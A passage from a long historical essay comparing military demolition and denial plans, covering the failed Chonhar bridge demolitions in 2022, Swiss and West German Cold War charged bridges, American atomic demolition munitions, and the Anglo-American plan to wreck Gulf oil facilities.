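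The threat shows how an attacker can intimidate operators before any order reaches them, although it did not stop the demolition at Balikpapan and can explain little about Palembang, where the refineries fell about ten days before the killings. An oil company's engineer has a harder choice than a naval captain, because his family and colleagues may live beside the refinery. At Balikpapan, those who had destroyed the installations could get away, and the Japanese took revenge on people who had stayed. A plan that evacuates only the demolition crew leaves others to face the reprisals.

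### Chonhar, 24 February 2022

Russia seized Crimea in 2014. One of the three routes from there to the rest of Ukraine ran through the village of Chonhar and over bridges. When Russia invaded in the early hours of 24 February 2022, its troops found the bridges intact and drove across them. Ukrainians have argued ever since about why the bridges were still standing.

*Reconstructing chronology of how Ukraine's Armed Forces prepared to defend the south* (2023) is the fullest account, based on the Ukrainian news site Ukrainska Pravda's interviews with commanders and military engineers. The engineers said they prepared the two road bridges and the railway bridge at Chonhar for demolition in 2015, along with four nearby dams. They checked the circuits twice a month, signing a logbook each time. In autumn 2021 they replaced the explosive component of every mine, for the first time in the south,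 and they made their last inspection on 15 February 2022. If the logbook is accurate, the equipment, at least, was well prepared.

People were much scarcer. A battalion of 300 marines, half of them conscripts, held a zone 238 kilometres wide. Ivan Sestryvatovskyi, a 48-year-old marine, was to fire the charges on the road bridges. He was not an engineer but had trained with the firing device. He spent fourteen months as a prisoner of war before he could tell his story in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian marine tells his story of trying to blow up bridges* (2023).

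At about three in the morning Sestryvatovskyi and his commander connected the firing device, following instructions that engineers had left in sealed envelopes. The commander was to give the order to fire after receiving one from above. Shelling began at about 04:30. The radios did not work, the commander was running from position to position, and it was too loud for anyone to hear a shout. After about ten minutes Sestryvatovskyi decided to fire without an order. Nothing happened. He checked the wires, reconnected them and tried again, three times in all, and then withdrew.

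Accounts differ on whether he had permission. The battalion's commander, Vadym Rymarenko, told Ukrainska Pravda that the men responsible were to blow up the bridges on their own if communications failed. That would be ordinary predelegation. Sestryvatovskyi says he made the decision himself, and Rymarenko has an obvious interest in showing that he left proper instructions. In either case, Sestryvatovskyi did not wait. If he remembers the times correctly, he tried to detonate the charges about twenty minutes before the defenders received the signal for full-scale aggression at 05:00.

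### Why the charges did not go off

The most damaging theory is that somebody on the Ukrainian side removed the explosives before the invasion. Associates of the former president Petro Poroshenko have spread it and accused President Zelenskyy's office of treason. Ukrainska Pravda's *Marine explains for the first time how he tried to blow up* (2023) notes that the General Staff denied it in 2022. But Telishevska's *Weʼll manage with it after the victory* reports that Oleksii Reznikov, the defence minister at the time, promised an investigation after the war into who had "demined" Chonhar, as if the removal were a fact. Reznikov added that civilian authorities had no say over laying charges or setting them off.

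The evidence is mostly against this theory. The engineers say that removing the charges would have left traces in orders and reports, and law enforcement sources told Ukrainska Pravda that they had found no sign of a removal. The charges on the railway bridge at Chonhar exploded but didn't destroy it, and the marines blew up three of the four dams. A general order to clear the explosives from the Crimean border can't explain those explosions. The logbook is weaker evidence because the unit that kept it was also responsible for the charges, and because it doesn't show what happened to the road bridges in the nine days after the last inspection.

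Shellfire could have cut the wires. Sestryvatovskyi thinks this is one of two possibilities, and an engineer from the regiment that looked after the charges said that falling debris often breaks firing circuits. Major General Andrii Sokolov, who commanded the southern forces, also came to believe that Russian rocket artillery had disabled the explosives. This theory fits a circuit that passed inspection and then failed under bombardment. But nobody has produced the broken wire, and all three men would look better if the theory were true.

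Sestryvatovskyi's other possibility is that Russian saboteurs reached the bridges first. The charges would not have been hard to find, since signs marked the mined areas and local people knew where they were. Ukrainian authorities later notified a senior security-service officer that they suspected him of treason. He had attended a planning meeting for the defence in January, and the head of the regional council told Ukrainska Pravda that people believed he had given the Russians the layout of the minefields. The accusation is unproven, and none of this shows that anybody tampered with the bridges.

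Sestryvatovskyi acted without an order and the explosives still failed, so the missing order explains less than it seems to. It may have delayed the attempt at the road bridges by ten minutes, and the circuit may still have worked when the shelling began. If so, a marine with clear permission to detonate the explosives when the first shell landed might have succeeded.

Russian numbers also explain only part of what happened. The General Staff said that the bridge was mined but that the defenders faced an enemy fifteen times stronger. Sokolov made a similar point, and Fornusek (2023), in *General*, quotes his figures of 1,500 Ukrainian troops in the south against 20,000 Russians. The imbalance explains why no engineer could come and repair the circuit and why Rymarenko ordered a retreat at 07:05, but not why the device failed at about 04:40, when the marines still held the position.

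Faulty or badly placed charges would be a simpler explanation, and results elsewhere make it more plausible. An explosion that leaves a railway bridge standing suggests that the charges were too small or in the wrong place, and one of the three dams that the marines blew up also suffered little damage. Neither result proves anything about the road bridges, where nothing exploded. Damaged wires seem the most likely cause there, but the evidence is circumstantial.

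### The official inquiry

Ukraine's State Bureau of Investigation opened a criminal case in April 2022, covering possible negligence and treason. Military investigators would normally start at the bridge, but it was under Russian occupation. The man who had tried to fire the charges came home in April 2023, and according to Ukrainska Pravda, investigators questioned him only after his interview appeared in July. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's State Bureau of Investigations reveals how it investigates rapid occupation* (2023), the bureau replied that the timing of questioning depended on whether it could find people and whether they could attend.

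The inquiry goes well beyond the wiring. Euromaidan Press' *Who’s to blame?* describes it as an examination of whether the commanders in the south, Sokolov among them, missed signs of the attack and prepared their troops badly. The latest detailed account is 112.ua's *Occupation of Southern Ukraine*, from about three years into the investigation. By then the bureau had questioned more than 500 people, commissioned eight expert examinations and gone through two years of officers' telephone records. It did not suspect anyone of treason in the south. (112.ua also mentions the arrest of two generals and a colonel. Meduza's *Ukraine arrests military officers for negligence that allegedly enabled Russian breakthrough* (2025) makes clear that those arrests concern the loss of territory near Kharkiv in May 2024.)

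The bureau has not published an explanation of why the charges failed. In February 2026 prm.ua's *Chongar*, a commentary hostile to the government, still called the questions unanswered. They may remain so, because Sestryvatovskyi's commander is dead and the bridge has since come under missile attack, which may have destroyed any traces of the circuit.

### The Henichesk bridge

Another bridge, at Henichesk on the coast to the east, had no permanent firing circuit. It lay further from the Russian lines, and the marines had too few people to guard a charged bridge around the clock, so they kept trailers loaded with explosives in a nearby village. On the morning of the invasion, a marine named Vitalii Skakun was to bring the explosives to the bridge, connect the wires, move to a safe distance and set off the charges. He blew up the bridge and died in the explosion.

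Skakun's superiors disagree about what went wrong. Rymarenko had heard that the wire was broken, that Skakun ran to reconnect it and that it was too short for him to get clear. Sokolov told Ukrainska Pravda that Russian shelling set off the explosives while Skakun was still there. Ukraine made Skakun a Hero of Ukraine for sacrificing himself, but if Sokolov is right, Skakun may not have fired the charges. Fornusek also reports Sokolov as saying that Skakun only partially destroyed the bridge.

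One bridge of each kind is too little evidence to conclude that the improvised method was better than the prepared one, and a plan that kills the person carrying it out is not one to copy. Still, Skakun's explosives had not spent seven years on a marked bridge within range of Russian guns. Keeping them in a village also removed most of the danger of a false activation under civilian traffic. But it left more tasks for the morning of the attack, any of which could have gone wrong.

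At both Ukrainian bridges, the men on site seem to have done what they could without waiting for headquarters. At Toulon, where the results were far better, most of the captains had Laborde's signal. But the lack of an order did not stop the marines from trying, so the difference in results lies mainly in how much depended on one person and one method. Laborde's fleet had dozens of crews who slept beside their explosives and could flood a ship if the charges failed, so one hesitant captain or one disarmed charge made little difference to the total. Sestryvatovskyi had one firing device and no other way to bring the bridges down. Authority to act without an order is useful in a surprise attack, but it can't compensate for a failed firing circuit.

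### What the intact bridges were worth

Sestryvatovskyi believes blowing up the Chonhar bridges would have delayed the Russians by perhaps an hour and a half, because they had come ready to lay pontoons. He may be right about the first day, but Russia went on using the crossing to supply its troops for years. In June 2023 Ukraine hit it with cruise missiles, and a senior officer quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian forces confirm missile attack on Chonhar Bridge in Crimea* (2023) said the damage had considerably complicated Russian ammunition supplies. The Russian-installed head of Crimea said traffic was still getting through by another route. Ukraine was still attacking these crossings three years later, when the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 11, 2026* (2026) cited a Russian Telegram channel's claim that strikes had seriously damaged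 the Chonhar bridge.

Further inland, Ukraine had not mined the bridges over the Dnipro. Sokolov said that he lacked the explosives and people to do it, and that another command was responsible for the river. Those bridges helped the Russians take Kherson, but they were also the way out for civilians and for Ukrainian troops cut off by the invasion. Two tank companies fought for the Antonivka bridge on the first day so that their brigade could escape across it.

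According to Fornusek, Sokolov concludes that the crossings from Crimea should have been blown up long before Russian forces reached them. The head of one of the units involved told Ukrainska Pravda much the same, but added that the decision would have been far harder than it now looks. Ukraine was not under martial law, Russia had threatened for months without attacking, the government was telling the public that talk of invasion was scaremongering, and civilians used the road. By 23 February the Russians had closed the border crossings without explanation, so blowing up the bridges that evening would have affected civilians less than at any time before. But an officer who gave the order would still have been destroying Ukrainian bridges in peacetime, based on a forecast that his government was publicly denying.

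## Charged bridges in Switzerland and West Germany during the Cold War

Switzerland kept explosives for nearly four decades in bridges, tunnels and roads that stayed open to ordinary traffic. Ukraine, by comparison, kept them on the Chonhar bridges for about seven years before it needed them. West Germany prepared several thousand sites but planned to bring in the explosives only when war looked likely. Neither Switzerland nor West Germany was invaded, so nobody knows how many of the demolitions would have worked. But both armies had to keep a denial plan ready year after year when nothing happened, a problem the defenders of Remagen and Palembang barely had time to face.

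### The Swiss charges

The Swiss began mining roads, bridges and tunnels in 1859, according to *Die Wunderwaffen der Schweizer Armee* (2017), the Verein Schweizer Armeemuseum's flyer for a history by Jürg Trick, an engineer who spent years planning such works for the federal government. The practice grew during the Second World War, when the army planned, from 1940, to withdraw into the Alps if Germany invaded and blow up the routes behind it, as the historian Peter Hug explains in *Quarter Century Later, Swiss Ditch Cold War Defence Relics*, an AFP report published by Naharnet. In 1975 the army combined its preparations into a single programme, the Permanent Explosive Deployment 75.

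Estimates of its size vary. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to dismantle Cold War defences*, originally a Financial Times article, gives roughly 2,000 structures at the peak, including roads and airstrips. Hug puts the peak in the 1980s, at between 2,000 and 3,000. John McPhee's 1984 book about the Swiss army, *La Place de la Concorde Suisse*, gives 3,000 as the officially published number. By 2001 the usual figure was about 1,000 key tunnels and bridges. Part of the difference probably comes from what people counted, and part from a real reduction after the Cold War.

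Only some of these sites held explosives all the time. According to Soulier (2006), in *Les ouvrages minés sur le territoire suisse*, an article in a newsletter for fortification enthusiasts, roads and road bridges had the explosive built in, while at railway bridges the army had installed the wiring ducts but would have added the charges later. Nobody seems to have published the number of permanently charged sites at the peak, though an army spokesman said in 2014 that the final removal affected several hundred.

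The best source on how the army looked after the charges is the Bundesrat's *Interpellation Gonseth* (1993), a written exchange between the Swiss government and Ruth Gonseth, a Green member of parliament. Gonseth had read in the press that the army was now sealing explosives into civilian structures. It had previously built only the chambers and stored the explosives elsewhere. She asked how the army had tested the explosive over long periods, and whether a repair crew might set it off by accident.

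The government replied that the army had been building explosives into structures wherever the construction allowed it for 16 years, which dates the change to about 1977. The oldest canisters still in use came from 1946 and were in perfect condition, with a practically unlimited storage life. The defence procurement agency monitored the explosive continuously with special instruments, and specialists removed it before any rebuilding or demolition work. The government mentioned no timetable for replacing it. At Chonhar, by contrast, Ukrainian engineers renewed the explosive part of every mine after about six years.

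Gonseth pointed out that some experts thought even TNT, which is fairly insensitive to shock, could ignite by itself. The government denied that there was any such danger. It knew of no case in which the built-in explosive had gone off by accident and damaged a structure. The army was defending its own programme here, and Gonseth declared herself only partly satisfied. Still, no such explosion has come to light in the decades since. (Trick's book does cover a small number of accidents, but it also deals with practice demolitions and with more than 150 years of history.)

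Another safeguard was to keep the ignition devices at what an army spokesman in Swissinfo's *Army to find and dispose of hidden explosives* called a safe distance from the charges. The German high command had used the same idea in 1944, when it told engineers to attach igniters only at the last moment. The Swiss version was more practical because the heavy work of placing the explosive was already done. A crew would have had to fetch the igniters, connect them and wait for the order.

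The crews came from the fortress troops, who according to Soulier were the only combat units with positions all over the country. They gave up the task shortly before 2006. It is much less clear who could have ordered them to fire, because the government did not tell parliament and later accounts by journalists and enthusiasts leave it out. This mattered less in peacetime, when the igniters were kept separate and a forged order could not have blown up a bridge without them. Once the army had mobilised and handed out the igniters, the outcome would have depended on how much discretion the crews had, as it did for Bratge and Friesenhahn at Remagen.

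### Who knew about the explosives

The Swiss public knew the system existed, and the army was happy for foreigners to know too. Visiting officers often asked about it, and the Verein Schweizer Armeemuseum believes it strengthened Switzerland's reputation for being ready to fight. The army kept the individual sites secret, which made sabotage harder but also left local people badly informed. A medieval wooden bridge over the Rhine connects the German town of Bad Säckingen with the Swiss village of Stein, and the bridge's foundations held hundreds of kilograms of TNT until October 2014. The head of Bad Säckingen's building authority told the Financial Times that he had not known about the explosives. The mayor of Stein knew the bridge had once contained them but thought they had been removed long before.

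This kind of secrecy becomes dangerous when something else goes wrong at the site. In October 2001 two lorries collided in the Gotthard road tunnel, the main road through the Swiss Alps, and started a fire that killed eleven people. The public then learned that the army kept several tonnes of explosives nearby. One report places them under the motorway lanes, while Swissinfo's *Army removes explosives from Gotthard tunnel depot*, from the week after the fire, describes a depot near the southern entrance. The army has always maintained that the fire could not have set them off, but it emptied the depot in time for the tunnel's reopening that December and promised to clear the explosives near the railway tunnel in January. Swissinfo's *Explosives removed from Gotthard tunnel area* reports the chief of the general staff's confirmation that the depot was empty.

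Clearing the rest took far longer. World Radio Switzerland's *Should roads and tunnels be mined again?* dates the first removals to 1991, and the army did not finish until the end of December 2014, a month later than it had announced. The army blamed the size of the task and the shortage of specialists who could handle the explosives safely. Hug blamed Swiss politics, which he said runs 10 to 20 years behind other countries. Both explanations are plausible, but the Gotthard depot suggests that a lack of public pressure also slowed the work. The army emptied that depot within two months once the whole country was watching, whereas most other sites drew no public attention.

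The army said it removed the charges because the threat had changed and mobile weapons could now do the same job with lower maintenance costs, not because of safety concerns. Some former soldiers thought Switzerland should have kept enough of the system to rebuild it, and that argument has returned since Russia invaded Ukraine. About ten years after the last removal, David Zuberbühler, a member of parliament for the right-wing Swiss People's Party, asked the government whether removing the charges had been a mistake. Switzerland could put explosives back into the surviving chambers, but it would first have to train people to look after them.

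### Mitholz

Gonseth's question also mentioned accidents at army munitions stores, including the one at Mitholz, a village in the Bernese Alps. On 19 December 1947, several large explosions in an underground depot there brought down part of the cliff above, killed nine people, injured many more, and damaged or destroyed several dozen houses. The official *Risikoanalyse* (2018) notes that only part of the munitions in the depot's six chambers exploded. The army cleared some of the remainder and left the rest under the rubble.

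For seventy years officials thought that what remained could do little harm. The army reopened part of the site and used it to store medical supplies and house soldiers. It reassessed the danger when considering a new use for the depot, and in 2018 the defence ministry told the villagers that the risk was unacceptably high. In 2023 parliament approved 2.59 billion Swiss francs to clear the site, and some villagers face years away from their homes during the work.

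The ministry still does not know exactly what the depot contains. A panel of its specialists, the Expertengruppe VBS, examined shells from two test digs and found that the heat of 1947 had made the explosive run out of many of them to some degree. But the effects of the fires varied across the depot, and the digs did not turn up every type of munition stored there. The ministry's fact sheet, *Risikoeinschätzung nach Abschluss der Sondiergrabungen im ehemaligen Bahnstollen* (2025), therefore concludes that uncertainty will remain until workers open the buried sections, which means the ministry cannot fully assess the danger of the clearance before it starts.

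The government was right to tell Gonseth that Mitholz differed from a charged bridge. The depot held enormous quantities of shells and bombs, while a bridge held a much smaller amount of a stable explosive with no igniter. The accident is a warning about depots, which supports the government's claim that building explosives into a bridge was considerably safer than storing them nearby. But it also shows how long an army can be wrong about old explosives. Officials assured people for decades that Mitholz was safe too, and they had no instruments inside the rubble that could have shown otherwise.

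### West Germany's empty shafts

West Germany expected any war to begin on its own territory, with Soviet tanks crossing the inner-German border. From 1958 its army, the Bundeswehr, built barriers along the roads the tanks would use. Most were shafts dug at important junctions and narrow points, and soldiers would have filled them with explosives in a crisis. The Bundeswehr also prepared bridges for demolition and installed obstacles that needed no explosives in some places.

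In *Wie viele Sprengschächte gibt es noch in Niedersachsen?* (2013), Oesterhelweg, Bertholdes-Sandrock and four other state legislators asked the government of Lower Saxony what had become of these sites. They put the national total at more than 6,000 by the end of the Cold War. They seem to have taken this figure from a newspaper article, and the government's reply did not confirm it. *Kalter Krieg in Deutschland* (Buchali, 2020) gives a similar number, which includes obstacles without explosives. By either count, West Germany prepared at least twice as many sites as Switzerland.

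Teams of army engineers called *Wallmeister*, an old title for the keepers of a fortress's ramparts, looked after these sites. Their work was secret, but anyone could see the round covers it left in the road, which looked like manhole covers but had a cross on top and often came in pairs. The Wallmeister kept a file on each site that an engineer unit new to the place could have followed, provided that the unit, the file and the explosives all arrived.

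British, American, Belgian and Dutch forces held long stretches of the front and would have relied on this work. A 1989 Bundestag paper lists barriers among the tasks that remained a national responsibility of the West German defence ministry, with the Bundeswehr helping NATO commanders to plan and prepare them in peacetime. West Germany thus kept some control over how its roads were prepared for demolition. But in a war, the decision to fire the charges would presumably have passed to whichever commander was fighting there, under the kind of orders set out in NATO's standard for demolition guards.

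Loading a site would have taken much longer than connecting an igniter, because the crew had to collect the explosives from a store, drive to the site through crisis traffic, place the charges and test the circuit. A road shaft might have taken an hour or two and a large bridge much of a day. A crew with ten shafts to load, at two hours each, would have needed twenty hours, not counting the driving. Crews would have had the least time to load the sites nearest the border, which were the most urgent.

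Buchali remarks that the plan would have carried out part of Hitler's Nero Decree after all. That is unfair to the Bundeswehr, which wanted to delay an invader until reinforcements arrived and did not plan to wreck factories and waterworks. But a German would understandably think of 1945, since many of the bridges had replaced ones that the Wehrmacht blew up.

After the Cold War, the Bundeswehr had little reason to hurry to remove its barriers because there were no explosives in the ground. In 2013 about 100 usable barriers remained in Lower Saxony, and their locations were still secret. The Wallmeister inspected them twice a year but made no repairs. The army removed a barrier at once if it endangered traffic, but otherwise waited until the road or bridge needed rebuilding.

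### Speed, safety and cost

The Swiss design was faster, which would have mattered most in a surprise attack, when the German crews might still have been loading lorries. It also spared the government an awkward decision during a crisis, because the Swiss had decided to charge each bridge years earlier, with hardly anyone noticing. In West Germany, putting explosives into motorway bridges during a diplomatic crisis would have alarmed the public and perhaps the Soviet Union. A chancellor might well have put it off, as Ukraine's leaders put off preparations that would have contradicted their own reassurances.

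In peacetime the German sites were safer because their shafts were empty, but the Bundeswehr still had to store the explosives somewhere. Each storage site held a larger danger than a single charged bridge, but there were fewer of them, and the Bundeswehr could guard them and keep the public away. In wartime, an air raid could have set off the charges on any permanently charged Swiss bridge, as a bomb did on the Mülheim bridge in 1944. The Germans could have reduced this risk by leaving a bridge empty until the enemy came close.

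Neither government published the figures needed to compare costs properly. The Verein Schweizer Armeemuseum calls the Swiss system relatively cheap, and it probably was compared with tanks or aircraft. But the army's spokesman said one advantage of the mobile weapons that replaced it was that they cost less to maintain. The Swiss paid for monitoring instruments, for scarce specialists and for removing the explosives whenever a bridge needed repairs. West Germany paid for stores and for the engineers who would have loaded the charges, but many of those engineers had other duties and would have been in the army anyway. The Bundeswehr told Lower Saxony that it could not say what its remaining shafts cost to maintain or remove.

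No one can know how well either system would have worked. Swiss troops practised demolitions, so they could at least check their explosives and their drill. But Friesenhahn's circuit at Remagen also passed its last test, and the Chonhar charges passed an inspection nine days before they failed. Both failed under shellfire, which no peacetime exercise reproduces. There is also no way to tell whether the Swiss charges deterred anyone, because the Soviet Union had plenty of other reasons not to invade Switzerland.

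### Atomic demolition munitions

The U.S. Army had atomic demolition munitions (ADMs) for obstacles that needed more explosive than any crew could place in time. These were small nuclear explosives that soldiers would carry or drive to a site and leave there. One ADM could block a mountain pass or collapse a long tunnel. The lightest type, in service from 1964, weighed about 70 kilograms in its case and could explode with the force of up to about 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The United States stored ADMs in West Germany and several other NATO countries, always under American custody.

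An ADM had to be in place before the enemy arrived, because no gun or aircraft could deliver it afterwards. Soldiers then had to stay close enough to guard it. If the front moved past them while they waited for permission to detonate it, the enemy could capture a nuclear weapon. Some ADM crews doubted that they would survive even if all went well. American veterans told Adam Rawnsley and David Brown, for a 2014 *Foreign Policy* article, that they had thought of the job as a suicide mission.

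The difficulty with ADMs was getting permission to use them in time. Only the president could release an American nuclear weapon, and a request from a corps in Germany had to go up through NATO's headquarters to Washington before the answer came back down. American planners in the 1970s allowed about a day for this. A Soviet armoured division might cover 40 kilometres or more in that time, and the best places for ADMs were often closer to the border than that.

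In the 1960s some NATO commanders and ministers therefore wanted the US president to delegate authority to use atomic demolition munitions (ADMs) in advance. Kai-Uwe von Hassel, the West German defence minister, argued in 1964 that ADMs had to be available at the very start of an attack. There was a serious case for treating them more like charged bridges than like missiles or other nuclear weapons. An ADM would explode on NATO's own territory, and only if that territory was invaded, and it could not hit a Soviet city.

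American civilian officials, including Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, did not accept this. The first nuclear explosion of a war would be an enormous step wherever it happened, and Soviet commanders who saw a mushroom cloud might not realize it came from a mine. With predelegation, a colonel at the border might take that step during a confused clash that diplomats could still have stopped. A coded lock on the weapon would not have solved the problem, because someone still had to decide when to send the crew the code. The officials had the stronger argument, because blowing up a bridge too early at Remagen would have stranded some German troops, whereas a mistake with an ADM could have started a nuclear war.

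The West German public learned of the idea in December 1964, when the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* reported that General Heinz Trettner, the country's most senior soldier, favoured a belt of nuclear mines along the border with East Germany. The report caused an uproar, and the government denied that it planned to lay any mines in peacetime. People in the border districts still had good reason to object, because the mines would have exploded in or near their towns, at or just below ground level, where a nuclear explosion throws up a great deal of radioactive soil.

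They did not object to defence as such. The military historian Möllers (2022) writes that nobody in West Germany doubted its importance during the Cold War, which overstates the consensus but is broadly right about the main parties. A conventional charge would have left a crater in a village's road that engineers could have filled in after the war, whereas an ADM might have destroyed everything in the village that the army was supposed to be defending.

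Opposition also grew inside the government. Helmut Schmidt, who became defence minister in 1969, later recalled that he and his American counterpart, Melvin Laird, had quietly shelved the plans for a nuclear mine belt. In 1970 NATO agreed guidelines for the use of ADMs, and its general rules on consultation already gave special weight to the country on whose soil a nuclear weapon would explode. This was fair to the Germans, but it added another government to an approval process that was already too slow for ADMs to be used in time. American ADMs stayed in West Germany for more than a decade after Schmidt's intervention, even though timely approval to use them remained unlikely.

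In October 1983 NATO's defence ministers, meeting at Montebello in Canada, decided to withdraw 1,400 nuclear warheads from Europe. The United States removed its atomic demolition munitions (ADMs) from Europe over the next few years and had retired the last of them by the end of the decade.

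## The American and British plan to deny Middle Eastern oil, 1948 to the 1960s

From 1949 the United States and Britain prepared to wreck the oil industry around the Persian Gulf in case the Soviet Union invaded through Iran and Iraq. They wanted private oil companies to do much of the work. Whereas the Swiss and West German armies prepared to block roads in their own countries, this plan targeted countries whose governments had not been told. American and British companies ran most of the wells and refineries, so in one sense the planners would have been destroying their own side's assets. But the oil lay under other countries, and Saudi Arabia or Kuwait would have lost its main source of income.

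Nobody ever gave the order to carry out the plan. The record consists mostly of officials' secret reports on their own programme, along with interviews that a few participants gave in old age.

### From a shortage of troops to NSC 26

The denial plan began as a substitute for an army to defend the oilfields. Rosenberg (1976), in *The U.S. Navy and the Problem of Oil in a Future War*, describes how American naval planners looked for ways to hold the Gulf. Under one war plan, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved for planning purposes in May 1948, a battalion of Marines would have flown to Bahrain to help evacuate American citizens and possibly disable the oil installations. That autumn President Truman held the next defence budget to $14.4 billion, which made the argument over how to hold the oilfields pointless.

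The staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, had already drafted a plan to destroy the oil facilities. *Demolition and Abandonment of Oil Facilities and Fields in the Middle East* (1948), known as NSC 26, starts from the Joint Chiefs' view that the Allies could not hold the oil against a determined Soviet attack. Crews with their materials to hand could destroy the refineries, tanks and loading equipment within a few hours, but plugging the wells with concrete would take 30 to 60 days.

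An enemy without surface facilities could not use the oil even if the wells stayed open. The planners wanted to plug the wells to protect the oil, because Soviet troops might set fire to open wells when the Allies later drove them out. A plugged well would never produce again, but the oil would stay in the ground until the companies drilled new wells.

Both measures were a last resort for a field that the Allies had no reasonable chance of keeping. The Secretary of State could authorize them and could delegate that authority. The council's staff conceded that the United States had no right under international law to enter a friendly country in peacetime and destroy its resources without consent. They still let the Secretary of State decide whether to tell Saudi Arabia's King Ibn Saud about the plan. They recommended no policy on compensation, though they thought justice required the government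 to consider it.

Truman approved a revised version, NSC 26/2, on 10 January 1949. The National Security Council's *Removal and Demolition of Oil Facilities, Equipment and Supplies* (1948) adds the removal of key parts and stocks, much as Speer's paralysis policy had done in German factories. It leaves plugging for further study and calls for a study of "radiological measures". According to Everly and Crumpley's *Truman OK'd sabotage plot* (1996), this meant scattering radioactive material to make an oilfield uninhabitable, an idea officials rejected as impractical.

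### An oil company as the demolition crew

Four American oil companies owned the Arabian American Oil Company, or Aramco, which held almost all the oil rights in Saudi Arabia. Aramco's engineers knew which parts of the refinery would be hardest to replace, so the planners wanted the company to form the demolition force from its own American employees. A State Department officer at Dhahran, where Aramco had its field headquarters, would check that the force had its training and materials.

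Parker Hart, the first consul general to hold that job, told Everly and Crumpley that an official had briefed him at a private club in Washington in 1949. At Dhahran he had a special telephone line to Washington for the oil plan. Everly (2016) writes in *The Top-Secret Cold War Plan* that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had also arranged a channel for sending the order from the Secretary of State to a boat off the Saudi coast.

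The CIA worked out the details with Aramco, and CIA officer George Prussing described them to British officials in May 1951. Aramco had chosen 645 employees for the plan, of whom 45 knew all of it and most of the rest knew only their own tasks. Five CIA agents held ordinary jobs in the company, such as storekeeper, and reported on its preparations. One Aramco executive and one State Department official knew who they were. The aim was to keep Saudi oil and fuel from Soviet forces for up to a year by destroying stocks and a limited number of vital parts. The staff would then leave the country. They would hold military commissions, which the company hoped would save them from being executed as saboteurs. The fear of execution was reasonable after the Japanese reprisals at Balikpapan in 1942.

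These figures come from British notes on a briefing in which Prussing was trying to persuade the British to adopt the same method, so they probably show the plan at its best. Employees earmarked for the plan had not necessarily agreed to take part.

Accounts differ on how the explosives were stored. Hart remembered CIA technicians burying perhaps a few crates in the desert as a trial, then doubting that they could hide large quantities from the Bedouin. According to Everly, a handful of American employees stored 20,000 pounds (about nine tonnes) on Aramco's property, and nobody became suspicious, because the company used explosives in its normal work. An official report from 1953 also describes stocks in three oilfield stores, enough for the producing areas and the refinery. Hart left Dhahran in August 1951 and may have known only about the trial.

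Accounts differ on how willing Aramco was. Everly writes that the company joined the effort eagerly and volunteered its employees. Hart recalled executives who had no enthusiasm for blowing up their own equipment and wanted to inform the king. Both could be true, since Everly's account of the early cooperation centres on Terry Duce, the vice-president who handled relations with governments and loved secret work, while Hart dealt with the company's top executives from his post at Dhahran.

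### Britain's plans for Iran and Iraq

Britain was responsible for the plan in Iran and Iraq. In Iran, the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, later British Petroleum, ran the world's largest refinery at Abadan. Its chairman learned in late 1950 that the planners expected hundreds of his employees to take part. He withdrew the company from the plan because he feared that Iran would expel it if the plan became public. That December, a Tehran newspaper reported rumours of British talks about destroying Iran's oil industry in a war, and a company executive privately admitted that the story was close to the truth.

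The chairman gave way under pressure, but he insisted on approving any order himself until he was sure the company could recover its losses. For a short time, he could therefore have blocked a wartime order from the British government. The government also hid the company's cooperation from the Americans, in case an American competitor leaked it to Iran.

Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in the spring of 1951, and Britain lost the people who knew the refinery at Abadan. Nothing suggests that the newspaper story caused the nationalisation, since Iranians had older grievances against the company. In a paper included in the National Security Council's *Sixth Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953), the British judged that demolition at Abadan would be extremely hazardous without the company's staff. They had no troops to spare, so the only option left was bombing, which would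 almost certainly kill many people. Britain asked the United States to accept joint responsibility for the effects, and the State Department replied that a formal agreement was unnecessary for the time being.

In Iraq, army engineers and oil company volunteers would have done the work. They needed 24 hours from the troops' arrival at each site, or six hours for the most vital parts. The Iraq Petroleum Company warned that a similar effort had gone wrong in the Second World War, when troops and company staff carried out some demolitions but put others off until the enemy was close. By then the Iraqi authorities had posted guards at the installations and put British staff under surveillance, which prevented the remaining demolitions. A host government can physically stop a denial plan as well as object to it, and a plan that relies on surprise works only if the crews finish before anyone notices.

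### Why Aramco stopped

On 4 March 1952 Aramco told the American government that it would do no more planning for surface demolition unless the Saudi government approved. In July it said it could no longer take part in such planning in Saudi Arabia at all, and asked the American government to remove the special explosives and the plans from its property. It was willing to keep preparing to plug wells, which it thought it could explain to the Saudis as a way to protect their oil.

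Aramco had more to lose than when it first agreed to help. According to Everly, its production had more than doubled since 1948. More employees were learning to use explosives and more of the workforce was Saudi, so managers expected the secret to get out. They had also just seen Iran take over Anglo-Iranian. The National Security Council's *Seventh Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953) notes that Aramco was in delicate talks over Saudi demands for more benefits from its concession, and a leak could have ruined the talks.

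American officials refused to tell the Saudis about the plan because they did not trust the Saudi government to keep it secret. They were also about to ask Middle Eastern countries to join a defence alliance, and they expected those countries to see a plan to destroy the oilfields as a sign that the West would abandon them. The officials were probably right about the reaction, but that meant they were relying on the silence of governments they expected to object if told.

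The explosives stayed where they were because officials thought moving them was more likely to expose the plan than leaving them, and because the only other place to store them, the American airfield at Dhahran, had no room. By September, officials still had not answered the company's request.

None of the four companies in the American part of the plan would accept responsibility for carrying it out, and they believed their employment contracts gave them no right to order staff to do it. All except Bahrain Petroleum also wanted the local government's agreement before destroying their own property. Kuwait Oil asked for a written statement that it had acted on American instructions. The State Department replied in April 1952 that government files already contained ample evidence of this.

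By September American officials had accepted the idea of letters. At talks in London they suggested one letter requisitioning the property for destruction, one stating that the staff were acting as individuals under government orders, and one declaring that the two governments intended to seek the local ruler's approval. Participants recommended preparing the letters in advance but delivering them only when the order came, when the ruler's approval would have made little difference.

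### Readiness at the start of 1953

American officials wrote in September 1952 that pre-war plans to deny oil had "never before been so perfected". The National Security Council's sixth report describes the state of the plans four months later. The table draws on that report and the British paper from the London talks.

| Country | Who would carry out the plan | Surface plans | Explosives | Plugging of wells |
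|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco volunteers | Unfinished; company planning in the field had stopped | In three oilfield stores; none at the pipeline stations | Planned, with extra equipment on site |
| Bahrain | Company volunteers | Complete | Not yet delivered | Planned, with extra equipment on site |
| Kuwait | Company volunteers | Complete | Bought but not shipped | Planned |
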